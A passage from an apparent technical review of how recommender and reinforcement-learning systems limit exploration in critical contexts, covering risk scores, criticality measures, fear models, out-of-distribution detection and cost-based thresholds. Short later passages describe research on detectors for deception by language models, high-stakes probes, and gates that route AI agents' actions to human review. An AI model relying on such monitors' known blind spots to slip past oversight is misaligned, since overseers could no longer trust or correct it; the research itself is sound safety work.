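Unlike the earlier rule, R-UCB was also tested on real users. Bouneffouf randomly split 3,000 users of the Nomalys application into three groups. In the first week, nobody received recommendations. In the second week, each group received them from a different algorithm: R-UCB, VDBE-UCB or EG-UCB, which combines UCB with the EG method from the earlier study. He then counted how many previously unseen documents each person used.

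| New documents used per person | R-UCB | VDBE-UCB | EG-UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1, no recommendations | 17.12 | 16.31 | 16.63 |
| Week 2, with recommendations | 29 | 23.21 | 22.12 |
| Of these, recommended before use | 6.3 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

The R-UCB group used about six more new documents per person than the VDBE-UCB group in the second week. Random assignment makes this the best evidence that R-UCB changed what people did. However, only 1.6 of those six documents had appeared in the recommendations before people used them. Bouneffouf believes that exploration led people indirectly to most of the others. That is possible, since one useful document can lead to another, but he didn't trace how people found them. He calls the difference between the groups significant without giving a margin of error.

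More important, the test measured how much people used new documents, which is a sign of successful exploration. It didn't measure whether R-UCB kept exploration from bothering people at the wrong time, which is its purpose. A salesperson who found five useful documents on Sunday and received an irrelevant one in front of a client on Monday would count as a success. Bouneffouf didn't break down the live results by risk or ask users whether the recommendations had disturbed them. People spent about the same time on each document in all three groups, which is mildly reassuring about the quality of what they opened.

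### Later uses of the risk score

*Context-Based Information Retrieval in Risky Environment* (Bouneffouf, 2014) applied the three-part risk score to a company search engine, and comes closest to testing whether the extra parts of the score help. Bouneffouf randomly assigned 3,500 users to three systems for 28 days. The system with the full score averaged 0.82 clicks on the top ten results per search, compared with 0.74 for one that used similarity alone and 0.52 for one without exploration. People also spent longer on each document with the full score, 1.86 minutes against 1.65. But as with the earlier rule, the gain may come partly from a different average exploration rate, which he doesn't report. The paper also reprints the faulty 2013 formula for ε, and its ranking formula, as printed, would make the system without exploration rank everything at random. These may be only misprints, but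 if the software followed them, the study didn't compare the systems it describes.

In the study of boredom, Bouneffouf used the risk score to weaken the system's preference for "fresh" documents, those the user has probably forgotten, in risky contexts. He added this preference to Thompson sampling, a standard bandit method that keeps a probability distribution for each document's click rate, draws a random value from each distribution and recommends the document with the highest draw. Here ε is the weight given to freshness, and he lowered its minimum to 0.05.

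In a 28-day trial with 3,500 users in five groups, the version that adjusted to risk scored 0.654 on the trial's measure of clicks. A version with the weight fixed at 0.5 scored 0.619, and ordinary Thompson sampling scored 0.495. Adjusting to risk therefore scored about 6% higher than the fixed weight, which is a small part of the total gain over Thompson sampling. That 6% may be partly due to a lower average weight, since 0.5 was the top of the adjustable range. A fixed weight of 0.3 would have been a fairer comparison.

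The evidence for the score so far comes from its inventor, Bouneffouf, who returned to the subject in a 2016 conference paper, *Contextual bandit algorithm for risk-aware recommender systems*. No independent group appears to have replicated the R-UCB results. Other researchers have used "risk-aware" to refer to different risks. The thesis *Personalized Risk Aware Recommender Systems* addresses the risk that an online shopper will leave without buying, and includes a method for predicting how many product categories a user will accept in one list. *Playing It Safe*, by Dunkel, Hermoso and Ilarri, considers the risk that visitors will catch a virus in a crowded room, using the Museum of Modern Art as a case study.

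## What makes a context critical

Both of Bouneffouf's rules depend on a judgment about which contexts are critical, and R-UCB's risk score mixes quite different kinds of evidence for it. The wider literature uses "critical" in at least five senses:

- An expert has named the context critical, as with Bouneffouf's lists.
- The stakes are high, meaning that all rewards and losses are larger than usual by the same factor.
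- The outcome depends heavily on which action the system chooses.
- A known catastrophe is only a few steps away.
- The system is uncertain, because its estimates of the actions' values are still changing.

Most work on the last three comes from reinforcement learning, where an action affects what happens next as well as the immediate reward. Researchers in this field call the context a state and the learning system an agent. The Q-value of an action, Q(s, a), is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy. In a simple bandit problem, the Q-value is the action's average reward.

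### Three hard cases

For an agent on a narrow path between two cliffs, a step to either side is fatal. For a car sliding on ice towards a barrier, the steering no longer works, so every action is equally bad. In *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, Spielberg and Azaria (2022) test their definition of criticality on a third case, a car on a straight, empty road. Most small adjustments are harmless there, but a sudden turn of the wheel could send the car into a wall.

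| Sense of "critical" | Path between cliffs | Sliding on ice | Straight road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by an expert | Probably | Probably | Easily forgotten |
| High stakes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive to the choice | Yes | No | Depends on the scoring |
| Close to a catastrophe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uncertain | Only at first | Only at first | Only at first |

Random exploration should stop on the path and on the road. It does no extra harm on the ice, where a random action is no worse than any other. Judging by high stakes or closeness to catastrophe would wrongly mark the ice as critical. Uncertainty fades in all three cases as the agent gains experience, even if the danger remains.

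High stakes are a weaker reason to stop exploring than they seem. Suppose an untried action has an even chance of being better than the usual one by 0.1 per round, and otherwise loses 10 on its only trial. If the context will recur 200 times, the expected gain from trying the action is 0.5 × 0.1 × 200 = 10 and the expected loss is 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the trial is worth making. Multiplying every reward and loss by 1,000 gives 10,000 against 5,000, which leaves the decision the same. The decision changes if only the losses grow, as they did in the earlier table of ordinary and critical contexts, or if the system can learn the same thing in a context where a bad trial loses less.

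### How much the choice matters

Spielberg and Azaria (2019), in *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed rating each state from 0 to 1, in proportion to the variance of its Q-values across actions under the best policy. They compare the rating to a driving instructor's warning to watch out, which doesn't tell the student whether to brake or steer. A human trainer would supply the ratings. Since trainers often don't know the best policy, Spielberg and Azaria left it out of the definition in 2022. They used the ratings to decide how far ahead the agent should look when updating its estimates, so their experiments don't test whether the agent should explore less in critical states.

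One of their examples is a lifeguard robot. Throwing a life ring into the pool does little harm when nobody is in trouble, but when someone is drowning, throwing it to the wrong place or doing nothing may be fatal. The robot can therefore practice with random throws when the pool is safe, but should not make them in an emergency.

Variance classifies the three hard cases correctly only if the designer scores the harm realistically. Suppose survival is worth 1 and death −1. On the path, two of the four possible steps are fatal, and the variance is about 1. On the ice it is 0. If one of the car's 100 possible steering angles on the road hits the wall, the variance is only 0.04, so the road looks nearly as harmless as the ice. With death scored at −100, the variance rises to about 2,550 on the path and 101 on the road, and stays at 0 on the ice. A threshold of 10 would then classify all three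 correctly. Limiting rewards to a narrow range, as most of the theory does, makes the danger of the road hard to detect.

Spielberg and Azaria also suggest weighting each action by the probability that the agent will take it, which they think may be closer to what people regard as critical. If a good driver swerves into the wall once in a million opportunities, the weighted variance on the road is about 0.01 even with death scored at −100. This weighting is wrong for a gate that determines whether a random draw may override the driver, because the draw is as likely to produce the swerve as any other steering angle.

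Variance also doesn't distinguish danger from opportunity. A state where one action in 20 loses a unit has the same variance as a state where one action in 20 wins a unit. Random exploration is a poor idea in the first state but may be the only way to find the winning action in the second. Once the Q-values are known, the two states can be separated by the average loss from a random action, which is the best Q-value minus the mean. This loss is 0.05 in the first state and 0.95 in the second. By this measure, exploring looks more harmful in the second state, but that is true only after the agent has found the winning action.

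### Exploiting at the edge of a cliff

Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, used variance to decide when to stop exploring. They start with the variance of the total reward in a state and subtract the average variance that remains once the agent has chosen an action. The difference is the part that the choice accounts for:

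$$\mathrm{SI}(s)=\mathrm{Var}_{a}\,[\,Q(s,a)\,].$$

They call this the state importance, and they give every action equal weight. The agent treats the top 10% of states by importance as critical. In these states it exploits with probability 0.95 and otherwise acts at random, while in all other states it explores as usual. They keep the 5% of random actions because the estimates may still be wrong during learning, so their rule has an exploration floor, as R-UCB does.

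Their first test was an 11-by-11 maze with cliffs filling the middle column except for one gap. The agent started in one corner and had to reach the opposite one. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling, and either event ended the attempt. Ordinary ε-greedy began with ε at about 0.9 and reduced it almost to zero over 100,000 steps.

With ε at 0.9, an agent that already knows the way takes the right step through the gap 32.5% of the time and falls off 45% of the time. Under the new rule, those figures are 96% and 2.5%, so the agent reaches the far side more often and can explore there. Over 100 runs with each method, the median number of steps needed to learn the shortest path fell from 22,815 to 6,450, and the mean fell from 26,789 to 8,468.

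Karino and colleagues also tried to rule out the explanation that clouded Bouneffouf's results, a change in the total amount of exploration. They raised the exploration rate outside the critical states to

$$\varepsilon'=\frac{\varepsilon-0.05\times 0.1}{1-0.1},$$

which keeps the total about the same if the agent spends a tenth of its time in critical states. The gain therefore probably came from where the agent explored.

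They then ran each method 25 times for 2 million steps on two standard tests with neural networks. In Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle, the rule scored higher than ε-greedy from step 50,000 onwards. It sensibly flagged moments when the paddle had to move or the ball would be lost, but not a moment just before contact when the paddle was already in place and the agent could safely experiment with where to hit the ball.

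Walker2d is a simulated two-legged robot with a continuous range of movements, so the researchers estimated the variance from 1,000 randomly sampled actions. They compared the rule with the robot's usual random policy and with a version that exploited equally often but at arbitrary moments. The rule outperformed the usual policy from step 720,000 and the arbitrarily timed version from step 740,000. The second comparison is close to the shuffled control that Bouneffouf's evaluation lacked, and is the best evidence so far that timing matters.

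These results are evidence about the speed of learning. Karino and colleagues don't report how often the agents fell during training, and in Breakout and Walker2d they measured performance in separate trials without exploration. Their threshold is also relative, so it labels a tenth of the states critical however dangerous the environment is. Varying that share between 5% and 50% didn't significantly affect performance in the two larger tests, but it could greatly affect the number of accidents.

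### The same measure, the opposite rule

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CARL*, use nearly the same idea of criticality but reach the opposite policy. They train language models to answer questions by searching the web over several steps. To measure a step's criticality, they sample different actions at that point, let the model continue without randomness, and take the standard deviation of the final reward. In more than half of the 294 states they measured, drawn from 70 tasks, the choice of action had almost no effect on the outcome. In about 10%, the standard deviation was above 0.4.

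One method explores more at the critical steps and concentrates training on the few choices that decide the outcome. It achieved higher accuracy than the standard method while updating the model on 72% fewer actions.

The disagreement comes from what happens after a bad choice. In the cliff maze, a fall ends the attempt and the agent learns nothing about the cells beyond. Shen and colleagues can go back to a saved state and try another branch, and a failed search during training wastes only computing time. The variance alone doesn't determine the right policy, because an agent should practise a critical choice when mistakes do little harm but avoid exploring there when they do serious harm.

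### Estimating the danger without meeting it

A gate based on variance is circular because the agent has to estimate the Q-values by exploring, which the gate is supposed to limit. If all estimates start out equal, the gap in the cliff maze has a variance of 0, like every other cell, and the agent may have to fall before the gate can detect the danger.

An agent that wrongly considers a state harmless explores there and eventually discovers the mistake, perhaps through an accident. The opposite error lasts longer because the agent explores less in states it considers critical. With a 5% exploration floor and four actions, a random draw picks any particular action about once in 80 visits.

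Li (2026), in *The Variance of Thought*, works out this cost for the variance weighted by the agent's own policy. Suppose the agent takes a rare action with probability p and a common one otherwise, and their values differ by Δ. The weighted variance is then

$$\sigma^{2}=p(1-p)\,\Delta^{2}.$$

A tiny variance σ² in action values under the agent's policy may mean that the choice of action doesn't matter, or that the agent almost never takes one of the actions. The agent needs on the order of c²/σ² tries or more to observe an action whose value differs from the state's average by c. For example, if two actions differ in value by Δ = 1 and the agent takes one of them with probability p = 0.001, the variance is about 0.001 and the agent needs about 1,000 tries to observe that action.

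Li also gives a quick test for ruling out unimportant states without trying any actions. The weighted variance can't exceed 1 minus the sum of the squared action probabilities, so a state can't count as critical when the agent is confident in one action. In the example above, the limit is 0.002. The test is useful for its intended purpose, deciding where to spend effort in training language models. Used as a safety test, it would rule out the straight road, where the driver is confident but a swerve would still be fatal. Shen and colleagues identify critical steps by how widely the model spreads its probabilities over actions, and their shortcut has the same problem.

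Researchers can measure the harm from exploration directly in a simulator, where mistakes hurt nobody. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, define true criticality as the reward an agent can expect to lose if it takes n random actions in a row before returning to its policy. To estimate it, they save the state of a game and replay from that point many times with different random actions. The loss depends on how long the exploration lasts. In Beamrider, an Atari shooting game, a single random action usually does little harm, but 16 in a row usually do some, even in fairly quiet moments.

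The replays are too slow to run during play, so Grushin and colleagues use a quick substitute, such as the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values. From past replays, they estimate with about 95% confidence how many random actions the agent can take at each value of the substitute before the loss exceeds a chosen limit. They call this number the safety margin. For one Beamrider agent, 47% of its losses occurred at the lowest 5% of margins, but a gate that covered only those moments would still leave out more than half. The substitute can also miss dangerous situations, as in Pong, where the network seemed to underestimate the importance of some situations.

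### Learning to fear a catastrophe

In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) train a separate network, the fear model, to predict the probability of a catastrophe within the next k steps. This avoids estimating the value of every action. Someone has to define what counts as a catastrophe, but the agent only needs to recognise one after it has happened.

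Their motive was forgetting. A deep Q-network, which estimates Q-values with a neural network, learns from a limited store of recent experiences. Once it has learned to avoid an accident, accidents disappear from the store, the network forgets them, and the agent drifts back towards the danger. Intrinsic fear works as follows:

1. After a catastrophe, put the k states before it in a danger store and the earlier states of that attempt in a safe store. The number k is the fear radius.
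2. Train the fear model on equal numbers of examples from the two stores, so that rare accidents keep their influence.
3. When updating the Q-values, subtract λF(s′), where F(s′) is the predicted probability of catastrophe from the next state and λ, the fear factor, sets the size of the penalty.

In one toy game, the player earns more by standing higher on a hill but falls off if it goes too far. The ordinary agent kept falling periodically, while the agents with intrinsic fear eventually stopped. In the Atari game Asteroids, agents with intrinsic fear scored higher and lost fewer lives. In Seaquest they scored higher but lost lives at about the same rate, so penalizing danger doesn't always reduce it.

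The fear radius determines whether the warning arrives in time. Lipton and colleagues first tried a short radius in Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. In the bad runs, the model predicted danger only in the last five moves before the pole fell. Those moves were very close to catastrophe, but the agent could no longer prevent it. A radius of 20 gave earlier warnings.

A wide radius works poorly where safe paths are narrow. Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction q of its time in danger states, a perfect fear model reduces the average reward by at most λq. With λ = 0.5 and q = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.01 per step. But in the cliff maze, a radius of five would make more than three-quarters of the non-cliff cells danger states. Every route to the goal runs through them, so q would be large and the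 guarantee almost useless.

Intrinsic fear also leaves ε unchanged, so the agent acts at random with the same probability in danger states as elsewhere. It changes only which action looks best. A gate could use the fear model to lower ε, for example by multiplying it by 1 − F, but the fear model would first have to learn from real catastrophes.

In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) try to remove that requirement by giving the agent examples in advance. A network with a memory learns from 38 short sequences that approach danger and 38 that don't. It then compares the agent's last three observations with those in memory and penalises the agent when the match to the dangerous ones passes a threshold. This is similar to Bouneffouf's critical list, except that the network learns how to measure similarity and compares sequences of observations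 instead of single contexts.

The test used a simulated street where a wrong step ends the attempt but gives the agent no penalty to learn from. Each attempt lasts at most 150 steps.

| Version | Average length of attempt | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115 | 0 |
| Fear of single images | 61 | 0.028 |
| Threshold 0.25 | 129 | 0.057 |
| Threshold 0.60 | 135 | 0.026 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 108 | 0.082 |

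At a threshold of 0.25, almost anything resembling the examples triggers the penalty, and Sanchez and colleagues compare the result to an anxiety disorder. At 0.95, only close matches trigger it, so the agent takes more risks. The agents with low and middle thresholds lasted longer than those without fear, but all of them had average rewards close to zero, so they survived mostly without reaching the goal. An agent trained offline from a known good policy scored 0.769.

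The version whose fear penalty was based on single images did worst. The penalty was nearly constant, so the agent did best by ending the attempt quickly, even by dying. Sanchez and colleagues advise against using such methods in critical infrastructure because a badly set threshold may lead to unexpected risk-taking.

### When uncertainty calls for more exploration

Value-difference based exploration (VDBE), which Tokic proposed in 2010, takes the agent's own uncertainty as the reason to explore. When estimates are still changing a lot, the agent has more to learn, so ε goes up. When they settle, ε goes down. In the form that Zangirolami and Borrotti (2023), in *Dealing with uncertainty*, adapted for neural networks, the update is

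$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}=\lambda\,\frac{1-e^{-\Delta/\nu}}{1+e^{-\Delta/\nu}}+(1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon_{\text{old}},$$

where Δ is the size of the latest change in the estimated value, ν controls the sensitivity to changes and λ is now the weight on the newest one. They set ν to 1 and λ to 0.2, one divided by the number of actions. If ε is 0.5 and the estimates stop changing, ten updates bring it down to about 0.05.

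Now suppose the agent has reached ε = 0.05 and then has a crash that changes the estimate by 2. The formula raises ε to 0.19, which makes the agent nearly four times as likely to act at random. If it keeps a separate ε for each state, the increase applies in the state where it crashed. This is a sensible response to uncertainty, since the old estimate was badly wrong, but danger is a reason to explore less.

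Other methods for adapting ε share this limitation. Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee (2020), in *ε-BMC*, describe VDBE as heuristic and replace it with a Bayesian calculation. They treat ε as the weight of evidence for a model that does not use the current Q-values over one that relies on them. *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization* (2025) goes further and rewards a separate exploration policy for finding large prediction errors, which an unexpected crash would produce.

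Zangirolami and Borrotti compared seven ways of exploring in a driving simulator where the agent steers and each attempt ends in a collision. The most successful methods made exploratory choices with softmax, which gives actions with higher estimated values (Q-values) a higher probability. With their setting, an action whose Q-value is one unit below another's is about 22,000 times less likely to be chosen. The agent therefore almost never explores an action it knows is bad, whereas ε-greedy would keep choosing it. But softmax can't avoid a dangerous action until the agent has learned that it's dangerous.

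When a context is both new and dangerous, the agent's uncertainty gives it more to gain from a trial, but the trial may also do more harm. The learned measures mostly favour exploring in such a context. The variance is near zero if the estimates start equal, the fear model has no accidents to learn from, and VDBE keeps ε high until the estimates settle. Unless the agent can generalise from similar states, it needs something outside its own experience to stop it, such as an expert's list or a set of remembered examples. Even those help only if the new context resembles the listed or remembered ones in relevant ways.

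## How the similarity test goes wrong

A gate that compares contexts with an expert's list protects people only if four premises hold:

1. The list covers the dangers.
2. Similar contexts carry similar stakes.
3. The similarity measure captures what makes a context dangerous.
4. The threshold is in the right place.

Bouneffouf explicitly assumes in the R-UCB paper that similar situations carry the same risk. The rule's other premises are implicit, and all four can fail.

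### Dangers missing from the list

Suppose the critical list again has one entry, a workday lunch at a restaurant with a financial client, and a salesperson spends a holiday at a relative's hospital bedside. In the small invented trees used earlier, "hospital" and "relative" could be at depth 3 and share only the root with "restaurant" and "financial client". The similarity is then 0.33 + 0.50 + 0.33 = 1.17, so ε = 1 − 1.17/2.4 = 0.51, compared with 0.49 for a holiday at home with a friend. The system explores slightly more at the hospital than at home because the hospital visit is less similar to the business lunch.

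The formula treats distance from known dangers as evidence of safety. That is reasonable if the expert has thought of every kind of danger. Otherwise, some of the contexts with the highest exploration rates will be dangerous ones that the expert missed.

The alternative is to list contexts known to be safe and explore only near them. The safe list might contain the holiday at home with a friend. If "friend" and "relative" are sister categories, the hospital visit scores 0.40 + 1 + 0.67 = 2.07, which is below a threshold of 2.4, so the system only exploits there. The system learns less if an expert forgets to list a harmless context. Overlooking a dangerous context does no harm unless that context resembles one on the safe list.

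A safe list also relies on similarity, so it can let the system explore in a critical situation. An urgent call from the manager during a holiday at home matches the safe entry on place and time and scores 1 + 1 + 0.33 = 2.33. That is above a threshold of 2.3, so the system would explore during the call. Using both lists would help, because the system would then explore only in contexts that resemble a safe entry and don't resemble a critical one. This would still rule out exploration in almost every new kind of context, which might suit a robot better than a document recommender.

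### Recognizing what doesn't belong

A safe list works only if the system can detect when a context falls outside it. That is easy when a context is a triple of concepts, but much harder when it is a camera image or a conversation. Researchers call this task out-of-distribution detection and test it mostly on images. A detector scores how familiar each input looks, and the usual test sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs. The error rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs it accepts.

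In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a hard test from labelling mistakes in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They found 655 photographs in its validation set that belong to none of the classes, such as a Denison barb (a small fish) labelled as an electric ray. They paired eight image classifiers with 21 detectors, and the best combination still accepted 64.4% of these photographs.

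On 11 older sets of outsiders, the best detector for one of those classifiers had error rates ranging from 1.2% to 48.2%. A detector's error rate on one set is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on another. The outsiders that look most like familiar inputs are usually the hardest to detect. This is a problem for a safe list, which has to exclude dangerous contexts that resemble safe ones.

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that match images to text. They gave each model a list of labels for things outside the 1,000 classes, so that it could reject a photograph that matched one of those labels better than any of the classes.

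| Source of the outside labels | Outsiders wrongly accepted, average of eight models |
|---|---|
| General dictionary | 74.6% |
| Lookalikes of each known class, generated by a language model | 58.6% |
| Correct labels for the test photographs | 13.8% |

With the right list, the models could reject most outsiders, so the main weakness was the list's coverage. Adding the dictionary to the lookalikes didn't help on average. The dictionary method selects words far from the known classes, while the outsiders in this test were close to them. An expert drawing up a critical list might therefore do better to ask what could be mistaken for each safe context than to try to think of dangers in general.

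Detectors also make mistakes that no person would. In *ICONIC-444* (2026), a benchmark of 3.1 million images, the detector with the lowest average error accepted 90.6% of wood pellets as familiar in a task about almonds.

Some reported failures come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a detector that scored 0.326 on AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random outsider as less familiar than a random insider. Guessing would score 0.5. The supposed outsiders came from a class that was in both the model's training data and the sample defining "familiar". Properly removing that class raised the score to 0.911. But an audit of 24 standard benchmark pairs found that the usual way of building them doesn't introduce this fault, so the fault probably doesn't explain most of the high error rates.

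### What the similarity measure leaves out

Triples of location, time and company are easy to compare because they leave out most of the situation. Two workday lunches with the same client at the same restaurant score 3, the maximum, even if the client is about to sign a contract at one of them. The expert can't list that lunch separately, because the trees have no concept for what makes it different.

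The score also depends on how the designer drew the trees. In the earlier example, a café lunch with a telecom client scored 2.33, just below the threshold. If the designer adds a level near the top of the location tree, "café" and "restaurant" move from depth 3 to depth 4, and their similarity rises from 0.67 to 0.75. The same lunch now scores 2.42, so the system stops exploring there and adds the lunch to the critical list.

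A neural network could learn a measure of similarity from richer data, but it learns the features that help with its training task. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped heavily. A standard distance measure separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. A recommender trained to predict clicks could similarly fail to separate two contexts that produce similar clicks but carry very different risks.

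Li and colleagues found that choosing the features that best revealed one set of outsiders could make others harder to detect. Detectors based on the network's uncertainty still accepted over 60% of outsiders on average across 14 models, because a network can assign high confidence to a kind of object it wasn't trained on.

They also tried training a network with an "other" class. The familiar classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the examples of "other" were cups and skyscrapers. The network then recognized bottles and cans as "other", presumably because they resemble cups, but it often failed to recognize hamsters and mice as "other". A list of critical contexts has the same limitation, because the similarity test can miss a critical context that doesn't resemble any on the list.

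Another approach is to train a detector to recognize high stakes directly. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) did this for conversations where a language model's output could have serious real-world consequences, such as medical advice. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that use the model's internal activity, on invented conversations and tested them on quite different datasets, mostly of real text. The probes ranked conversations well, with an average AUROC above 0.91. But when false alarms were limited to 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model used as a detector.

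In the earlier example with 100 critical rounds out of 10,000, exploration caused an expected loss of 1,000 units in the critical rounds. A gate that detected 55% of those rounds would reduce the loss to 450 units, while also stopping exploration in about 99 harmless rounds. That trade-off is worthwhile, but nearly half of the harm remains. McKenzie and colleagues also removed ambiguous cases from their tests, so real cases may be harder to classify.

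Some of the probe's mistakes came from surface features. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency". It could also miss real danger presented humorously, or a harmful request buried in a harmless one about a trip to Barcelona.

A gate can also miss a danger because the evidence for it came earlier. *SEAM* (2026) tested AI agents that operate computers, on tasks where a fact about a person should have stopped the agent from confirming an action. Just before the confirmation, the researchers asked the agents whether anything should stop it. The agents answered "stop" in 29–45% of harmful tasks when the fact was on the current screen, but in 2–14% when they had read it in an email several screens before. A context limited to the present moment would leave out such earlier facts.

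### How the critical list grows

The 2012 rule adds every context that reaches the threshold to the critical list, so the list can gradually grow to include contexts that have little in common with any the expert named.

Suppose the expert lists only the workday lunch at a restaurant with a financial client. New contexts then arrive, each differing from the previous one in a single dimension, where their similarity is 0.4. In the invented trees, two concepts at depths 2 and 3 that share only the root have this similarity. "Home" and "family" are at depth 2, and "summer holiday" is at depth 3.

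| New context | Similarity to the last entry | Similarity to the original | ε from the original alone | Actual ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home, workday, financial client | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Home, summer holiday, financial client | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Home, summer holiday, family | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.50 | 0 |

Each context scores exactly 2.4 against the last entry, so the system adds it. After three steps, a rule about client lunches has stopped the system from exploring during a summer holiday at home with the family.

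The result depends on the order of events. If the family holiday had come first, it would have scored 1.2 and stayed off the list, and the system would have explored at a rate of 0.5. Two salespeople with the same habits could end up with quite different systems because one of them had a client call at home before going on holiday. The rule also never removes entries, so as the list grows, a context's similarity to the nearest entry can only rise or stay the same, and its exploration rate can only fall or stay the same.

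This makes the system cautious in the wrong places. The list spreads fastest through common contexts because they have many near neighbors. A rare dangerous context with no near neighbors is never added, so the system keeps exploring there. In the example, the system stops exploring during the family holiday but still explores at the hospital bedside, which scores below the threshold against every entry on the list.

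The simplest fix is to compare new contexts only with the entries that the expert named. This restores the family holiday's rate of 0.5 and keeps the first context in the table at 0. However, the system can no longer add dangers that the expert missed to the list on its own. It could instead propose additions for the expert to approve, which would be practical if there were only a few each week.

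Another option is to discount an entry by its distance from the expert's judgment. Each step in the table has an average similarity of 0.8 per dimension. Multiplying the averages along the chain gives 0.8³ = 0.51 for the family holiday, equivalent to a total of about 1.5, well below the threshold. R-UCB's comparison with a single central entry also limits drift, since a few peripheral additions are unlikely to move the center far. However, it leaves out listed dangers that are unlike the central one.

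### Where to set the threshold

The right threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. Let p be the probability that the present context is critical, V the value of exploring if it isn't, and H the expected harm of exploring if it is. The expected gain from exploring is

$$(1-p)V-pH.$$

The system should stop exploring when this is negative, which happens when

$$p>\frac{V}{V+H}.$$

If the harm H is 99V, the threshold is 1%. Out of 100 contexts at that threshold, 99 gain V each and one loses 99V, so exploration breaks even. If H is 9V, the threshold rises to 10%.

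Doctors make a similar calculation when they decide whether to treat someone who may not be ill. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's model for finding the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives this probability as 1/(1 + benefit/harm). If stopping exploration is the treatment, its benefit is the avoided harm H and its harm is the lost learning V, which gives the same formula.

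The formula favors a switch over a gradual scale. If the system explores at rate ε, its expected gain is ε times the expression above, so the best rate is either 0 or the highest allowed. A gradual scale makes sense if the system learns more from the first few trials than from later ones, or as a hedge when p is uncertain.

Tuning B for accuracy ignores how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that standard methods maximize accuracy, which implicitly sets the probability threshold at 0.5. That threshold would be right if a miss were no worse than a false alarm. But with H = 99V, exploring in a context with a 30% chance of being critical has an expected loss of 29V, even though calling the context "not critical" will usually be correct.

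The next table uses invented figures for 1,000 contexts, of which 10 are critical.

| Gate | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Cost if H = 99V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 99.0% | 990V |
| High B | 5 | 2 | 99.3% | 497V |
| Low B | 0 | 200 | 80.0% | 200V |

A designer who tunes for accuracy would choose the high threshold, even though it produces more than twice the loss of the low one. Even having no gate is more accurate than the low threshold. Bouneffouf tuned B for accuracy although he considered misses the worse error. Counting each miss 99 times would correct this.

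Elkan recommends estimating the probability for each case and then applying the threshold based on costs. A similarity score isn't a probability, so the designer would have to label a sample of contexts and find the share that is critical at each score. If 1% of contexts with a similarity of 1.5 turned out to be critical, and the share rose with similarity, B should be 1.5 instead of 2.4.

To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the contexts at a given similarity score are critical, someone would have to label about 300 of them and find no critical ones. According to the French paper, Bouneffouf chose the original threshold using a sample of about 180 contexts in total.

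Modern detectors also tend to rank cases better than they estimate probabilities. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested how well a commercial model could detect failures such as deception in other language models. The model was trained to give calibrated probabilities, so events it rates at 10% should happen about 10% of the time. It ranked cases well, with a median AUROC of 0.886, but the gap between its stated probabilities and the actual frequencies had a median of 0.168, compared with 0.074 expected from chance alone. An error of that size makes it risky to take a stated probability of 1% literally. Guo and colleagues suggest resetting the detector's threshold with ten labelled examples, which can improve ordinary classification but is far too few to locate a 1% threshold.

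Critical examples are the hardest to collect. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) studied a system that decides which cases can go without human review. Its method needs at least nine labelled serious events to limit misses to about 10% of such events. The main test had 31 labelled cases for setting the threshold, and only 7.1 of them were expected to be events, too few to set a usable one. The shortage of events limited performance more than the choice of rule did, according to the audit. By the same arithmetic, limiting misses to 1% would take at least 99 events.

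A single threshold for p also assumes that H is the same in every critical context. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulated AI agents whose mistakes varied in how much harm they would do. When a gate chose which actions to check by the probability of failure alone, 14.75% of runs had a harmful mistake. Multiplying that probability by the size of the consequences reduced the figure to 5.82% with the same amount of computation, but sent nearly twice as many actions to a human for approval. The simulation assumed how well each kind of check works, so it is better evidence about which actions to check than about how much harm a real gate would prevent.

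Zhang and colleagues also tried to certify a limit on the average harm from actions the system takes without a check, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible outcome. With 40,000 labelled records, the lowest limit they could certify was 0.014, although the true average was 0.0035. Their statistical test included a safety margin of about 0.01. This margin shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so reducing it to 0.001 would take about four million records.

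## Learning in low-stakes contexts for use in high-stakes ones

Even with a perfect threshold, a gate stops the system from exploring in critical contexts. This does little harm if the system can learn the same things in contexts where a bad trial loses less. *Adaptive Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff for Opportunistic Bandits* (Wu, Guo and Liu, 2018) builds a theory on that possibility, which is the best theoretical case for gating exploration.

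### Stakes as a multiplier

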